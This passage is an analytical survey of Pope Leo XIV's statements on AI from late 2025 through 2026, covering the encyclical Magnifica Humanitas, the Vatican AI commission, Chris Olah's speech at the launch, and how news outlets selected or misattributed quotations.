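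He quoted the note's description of healthcare workers as "guardians and servants of human life", a phrase the note takes from a 1995 encyclical by John Paul II. He did not repeat its firmest rule, that decisions about treatment must always remain with a human being, so the message alone does not give the Vatican's full position on AI in hospitals.

### The December address

On 5 December Leo received the participants in a conference on AI and "our common home", Francis's phrase for the earth, but he said almost nothing about the environment. In *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference*, Leo XIV (2025) asked how AI could serve the common good and not just "accumulate wealth and power in the hands of a few". He called human beings "co-workers in the work of creation", not passive consumers of what machines generate. He also criticized the "paralyzing idea" that AI's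 development follows an inevitable path, and asked governments, businesses, schools and citizens to share responsibility for it.

De Carvalho's Vatican News report, reposted by the Vietnamese site Nhip Cau Tam Giao as *Pope Leo on AI* (2025), again leads with the young. Its headline, that new generations "must be helped, not hindered", nearly repeats the June headline. She quotes Leo's remark about profit concentrated in a few hands halfway through, and his question about wealth and power only in the last part. Catholic News Agency's *How can AI serve the common good and not just the powerful* (2025) puts that question in the headline, while Glatz's *Don't be passive consumers of AI content, pope says* (2025) uses his line about consumers. All three quote Leo fairly, but someone who saw only the Vatican News headlines from June and December would think of him as a pope worried about children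 and screens, and would miss his criticism of the companies' power.

Later writers can repeat a news report's selection of quotations. Raicu's *on AI and the Ethical Criteria for Assessing Its Benefits and Risks*, a 2026 article from an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, quotes the December address as reported by Vatican News. The passage, on data and meaning, appears near the top of de Carvalho's report.

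L'Osservatore Romano gave a page to the conference on 6 December, with an extract from the introduction to the book presented there. This page criticises the companies much more plainly. Its unsigned introduction quotes the research coordinator, Anna Maria Tarantola, who writes that AI increasingly seems to enrich "a few technology giants". In the extract, Tolentino de Mendonça (2025), in *Per la cura della casa comune*, asks for a new Rerum Novarum for the age of algorithms and mentions platform workers and people shut out of the data economy. The cardinal heads the culture department, is one of the officials responsible for the Vatican's AI policy, and had signed *Antiqua et Nova*, which the extract misdates to 2024. The newspaper discloses on the page that its editor, Andrea Monda, had chaired one of the conference's two sessions.

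*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), the document Tolentino wanted, came the following May. It took up the December image of human beings who cooperate in the work of creation.

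## 2026: the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas and the statements that followed

Pope Leo's message for World Communications Day, dated 24 January 2026, is about AI, journalism, and human faces and voices. Software can now imitate a face or a voice well enough to fool a friend, and Leo treats this as a danger to human relationships as much as to the news. He asks media companies to label content that AI has made or altered and to protect journalists' authorship of their work.

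On 22 May the Dicastery for Communication and the culture department held a one-day conference on the message. Leo told the participants that the Church should help to shape digital technology and teach people to use it wisely. Devin Watkins reported on the conference for Vatican News. The copy of his report on a Ukrainian Catholic site discloses in brackets that one organiser is "our parent organization", which matters because he was covering his employer's event. Católico Periódico kept the disclosure but reworded it for its own readers. The copy in Independent Catholic News names both organisers, but its sentence about them doesn't mention the connection. That copy also has a different headline, about a challenge that is "not technological, but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what a human being is.

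The message also raises the question of what rules the Vatican's own journalists follow. Vatican City State has had guidelines on AI since January 2025, but the newsrooms belong to the Holy See, which is legally distinct from the state. The order creating the new AI commission mentions policies on AI inside the Holy See but does not set any. Readers of a portal published in dozens of languages would most want to know whether its editors use AI to translate and who checks the translations.

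### The AI commission

*Pope Leo XIV*, from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists the seven members of the commission that the Press Office announced on 16 May. Four are the departments for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication. The other three are the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate, which administers Vatican City State, send observers.

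The human development department coordinates the commission for its first year. Its present prefect, Sister Alessandra Smerilli, has entrusted the work to her predecessor, Cardinal Michael Czerny. Under the order, the coordinator helps the members to work together and exchange information. The department describes a more ambitious role on its own page, where it says the commission will also talk to outside experts, support local churches, watch for dangers and help to ensure that people's rights are "always protected". The last item is better read as a hope, because a body that exchanges information cannot ensure it. The page is dated 16 May but mentions the encyclical's publication on 25 May, so someone must have revised it later.

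Leo's order creating the commission is dated 12 May, three days before he signed the encyclical, so the commission was not an afterthought to the finished text. The order was published the day after the signing, and the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro, in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), gives that day as the date Leo created the commission.

### What is in Magnifica Humanitas

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it on 25 May. It has five chapters and 245 numbered paragraphs, according to LaPresse (2026), about twice as many as *Antiqua et Nova*. *Rerum Novarum* means "of new things", and the new things Leo XIII addressed were factories and the poverty around them. Leo XIV's introduction opens with a section on "the *res novae* of our time".

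The first two chapters of *Magnifica Humanitas* cover the history and principles of Catholic social teaching. The third, on technology and dominance, deals specifically with AI. The fourth is about truth, work and freedom, and the fifth about power, war and peace. This range of topics supports the description given at the launch by Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the head of the doctrine department, who said that the document was not simply "on" AI but about the human person in an age of technological power (The Catholic Herald, 2026).

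In the first sentence, Leo offers humanity a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. In Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower to heaven, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Leo contrasts this with Jerusalem, where Nehemiah gathered a discouraged people to repair the ruined walls. Both are building projects, so the choice is about what people build for and who takes part, not whether to have technology. He returns to the theme at the end of chapter three under the heading "Two cities and two loves", which comes from Augustine. Leo belongs to the Augustinian order.

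Leo has since cited the encyclical by paragraph in his speeches. These citations are a convenient guide to its positions on AI, and the wording below follows the speeches.

| Subject | Leo's position | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| International institutions | The world needs effective ones to protect the common good | 64 |
| AI's future | People must guide, change and sometimes reject its applications | 97, 104 |
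| What AI is | It has no experiences, body, joy or pain | 99 |
| Usefulness | It is a valuable tool that requires vigilance | 100 |
| Accountability | People must be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, and get a remedy for harm | 105, 107 |
| Disarmament | AI must be "disarmed" | 110 |
| Access | Justice includes a share in the benefits of innovation | 161 |
| Life, freedom and force | Decisions stay under informed and responsible human oversight | 198–200 |

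Paragraph 99 is firmer than Antiqua et Nova, which often limited its claims to what AI could "currently" do. Leo states without that qualification that "so-called artificial intelligences" do not feel joy or pain and do not know from within what love or work means. This is a claim about inner life, as is the note's view of thought, and a model's performance cannot settle either.

Chapter four's discussion of work covers unemployment, an economy that values dignity, and the prospects of families and young people. In his speech at the launch, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), Leo stated the principle that nobody "can be reduced to productivity, to cognitive performance, or to mere data". He also spoke of algorithms that deny people jobs or healthcare on the basis of prejudiced data. AI can therefore harm workers without replacing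 them, for example if a program rejects a job application before an employer reads it.

Concentrated power is a recurring concern for Pope Leo. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* lists it among the main dangers he named, along with inequality and weaker human relationships. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) summarizes his demands as robust regulation and developers who work for the common good rather than for profit. These demands go well beyond the Rome Call, whose signers promised good conduct but remained responsible for judging it themselves.

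### "Disarming" AI, and the passage on war

Leo admitted at the launch that "disarmed" was a strong word and said he had chosen it to attract attention. Catholic News Service and AFP both put it in their headlines. He defines disarming AI more broadly than the headlines suggest, as freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". A program that unfairly refuses someone medical care would need disarming in this sense, although it has nothing to do with weapons.

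Leo compared this with nuclear disarmament, which the Church has long supported. The comparison supports the moral point that a great technical power needs public control, but it is less useful as a guide to policy. Inspectors can count warheads, but they can't find an AI model's "logic" through a physical inspection, and the same model may help both a doctor and a military planner. Leo claimed only "a similar sense", and added that disarming was not enough without building.

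He is more definite about actual weapons. Angelus News reports that he calls for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare, and an AFP story in Gulf News, *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto*, quotes his line "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable".

Leo also writes in this chapter that the "just war" theory, which people have too often used to justify any war, "is now outdated", as quoted in USCCB's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love*. Just war theory is the traditional set of conditions for using force, such as a just cause and the exhaustion of other means. Leo is not arguing for pacifism, since he keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". But Antiqua et Nova had objected to autonomous weapons partly because they undermine war as a last resort, which is one of the theory's conditions. A Catholic who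 wants to use both documents has to either keep that condition while giving up the theory, or read "outdated" as a judgment on how governments have abused the theory. The second reading fits better, because Leo's sentence also criticizes how the theory has been used.

AFP's reporters interpreted the passage as a message to Donald Trump, though Leo did not name him.

### The presentation and Chris Olah

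Diplomats, journalists and senior officials filled the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May, according to *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. The least expected speaker was Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and leads its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Fortune (2026) described him as a billionaire and a self-declared atheist.

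Olah argued that the development of the most advanced AI cannot be left to the companies building it. According to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage*, he conceded that their incentives can pull researchers away from doing the right thing. He wanted "informed critics" and closed by asking religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to follow the pope in taking the subject seriously, according to OSV News.

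This admission deserves more weight than the promises in the Rome Call because Olah was speaking against his company's immediate interest. But Anthropic has built its reputation on being careful, and a seat near the pope does not hurt that reputation. The company published the full speech the same day in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), which describes his appearance as part of the company's initiative to widen the conversation about AI. AFP noted that Anthropic was also in a legal battle with the US military at the time, after opposing the use of its technology for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its position on weapons was therefore close to the pope's, which made Olah a more comfortable guest than someone from a company that had accepted such work.

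Leo thanked Olah "in a special way" and accepted his "invitation to walk together". He did not endorse Anthropic or its models, but by inviting Olah, the organisers publicly honoured one of several competing AI companies. Journalists covering the Vatican's dealings with these companies now have a reason to ask how the organisers chose him.

### Praise and criticism

In an editorial for Avvenire the day after the launch, Luigino Bruni (2026) calls the encyclical "a love letter" from the Church to humanity and admires its trusting view of men and women. Cusimano Love (2026) values it for practical reasons in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, published in an arms-control journal. She argues that the US government has largely given up its role in setting safeguards for AI, and that Leo is rallying citizens, builders and governments so that technology elites do not make the decisions alone.

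The Catholic critics said more about the Church than about AI. A commentator in the National Catholic Register found more humanism than Christian revelation in the text, and attributed this to the need to rebuild philosophical foundations in a culture that has lost a clear idea of the person. The humanist emphasis probably helps Leo reach readers like Olah, who can accept much of the argument without sharing his faith.

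A writer in Commonweal praised the encyclical's universal appeal but asked how a Church that does not recognise the full humanity of half its members can expect Silicon Valley to respect its sermon on dignity. Leo's argument could be sound even if the Church falls short of it. But the charge of hypocrisy weakens his position more than it would weaken a regulator's, because he cannot compel technology companies and must rely on persuasion.

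The Daily Compass, a conservative Catholic site, made the most searching complaint in a commentary on the Church's shift since the 1960s from defining things to narrating experience. Leo's use of "disarmed" is a fair example of this shift. He explains the word with images and cases, which suits a general audience, but diplomats drafting a ban on autonomous weapons need an exact definition of the weapons it covers, even if that definition doesn't have to come from an encyclical.

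### July to September

On 8 July Vatican News covered a message to the AI for Good Global Summit, a UN-led conference. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, signed the text (Holy See Press Office, 2026) and refers to the pope in the third person. It therefore conveys Leo's views but has less weight than a message he signs himself. Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) credits the pope in the headline and Parolin just below it.

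Parolin repeated Leo's account of how the encyclical grew out of listening to scientists, politicians, parents and teachers. In May, Leo had also described weapons systems "practically beyond any human reach". Parolin expressed the same fear as "the loss of human agency in critical areas", wording that no delegation could object to. The Vatican News report summarized the message fairly, moving straight from the listening to the "troubling" accounts, but neither the message nor the report conveys how alarmed Leo had sounded in May.

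In August Leo wrote to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences and warned against entrusting decisions about life to machines, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*. In September he asked the Pontifical Academy of Sciences for a "responsible and discerning approach" to AI and climate change, as Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change* reports. On 25 September he spoke at UNESCO in Paris about the risks of AI separated from ethics. InfoVaticana's *León XIV defiende en la UNESCO la vida* (2026) mentions AI in its summary, but its headline is about his defence of life from the womb to death.

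On 28 September he told journalists that concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" but were no cause for panic. A headline quoting only half of that would be accurate but misleading. Remarks to reporters carry much less authority than an encyclical, so this one should not be read as a retreat from the demand for regulation, which he repeated in more detail a month later.

### The October address

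On 30 October Leo received AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. He began by saying that they seemed to share an unease that people knew which direction to take but were not doing enough to move forward. The official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), then makes five points: AI's future is not fixed; machines are tools, not persons; people must never delegate certain decisions; AI must serve the common good; and the world needs institutions that can put ethical principles into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability.

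News agencies emphasized different parts of this short speech. Associated Press led with the institutions and called them the "most urgent" challenge, though Leo had said "perhaps the most urgent". Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the Austrian Catholic agency, also led with international rules and mentioned a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in its summary. The Japanese edition of AFP led with Leo's opposition to legal personhood for AI agents and reported that he placed responsibility on the people who develop them. Leo's passage on personhood refers to human responsibility in general, which could equally fall on the people who use them.

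The Associated Press report omits Leo's most specific request in the speech, that the states due to meet in Geneva in November take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The reporter mentions only the principle that machines should not make life-or-death decisions, which popes had already stated many times. The report also omits Leo's remark that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people cannot foresee or control. This was the closest he came that day to raising the fear of losing control of AI, and AI researchers would probably have found it the most interesting line.

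Leo names the Pontifical Academy for Life as the organiser. Associated Press reports that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the meeting, which the official text does not mention, and that the meeting gave the Vatican's AI commission a chance to question experts. The institute is an advocacy group that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its president, Max Tegmark, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*, though he was not an outside observer because his institute co-sponsored the meeting.

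The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attended a private session earlier that day and describes it in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Tegmark made recommendations for the commission, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the industry's current path untenable, and Valérie Pisano objected to treating AI's course as inevitable. The pope's first point closely resembles Pisano's, but he had already called inevitability a "paralyzing idea" in December 2025, so the point need not have come from the guests.

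Marcus quotes the five points in English, and one phrase differs from the Italian. Leo warns in the English version about a person "placed on a target list", while the Italian refers to a list of suspects. English readers will think of air strikes and Italian readers of the police, so the English sentence supports a ban on autonomous weapons much more directly. Anyone relying on it should compare the two versions.

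Leo's point about personhood is the most open to argument. He says that giving AI systems rights or legal personality could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". His worry has some support, because companies are already legal persons and their owners do sometimes shelter behind them. A defender of AI personhood could answer that injured people can also sue a company and be paid from its assets, so an AI system with compulsory insurance might make compensation easier. This would work only if lawmakers kept the developer and the user liable as well. People who are unsure about machine feelings can still accept Leo's objection, because it does not depend on his belief that machines feel nothing.

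### The Nobel peace laureates

On 2 December Leo addressed the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, held in Rome that week. He encouraged them to continue their efforts so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", as quoted in Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. The full address, which a Chinese Catholic site translated as *2026年12月2日向第20届诺贝尔和平奖得主世界峰会与会者致词* (Leo XIV, 2026), is brief and mild. Leo recalls John Paul II's appeal to an earlier summit, calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and asks the laureates to help keep it from becoming a means of division, domination or violence. He proposes no new measures and does not repeat the October call for a weapons ban.

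The summary attached to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* (2026) is far more dramatic. It warns that AI "could generate disasters of enormous proportions" and cites experts who see "up to a 20% risk that AI could destroy humanity". Neither statement is in Leo's address. Readers who see only the headline and summary, as in search results, could easily attribute both to the pope.
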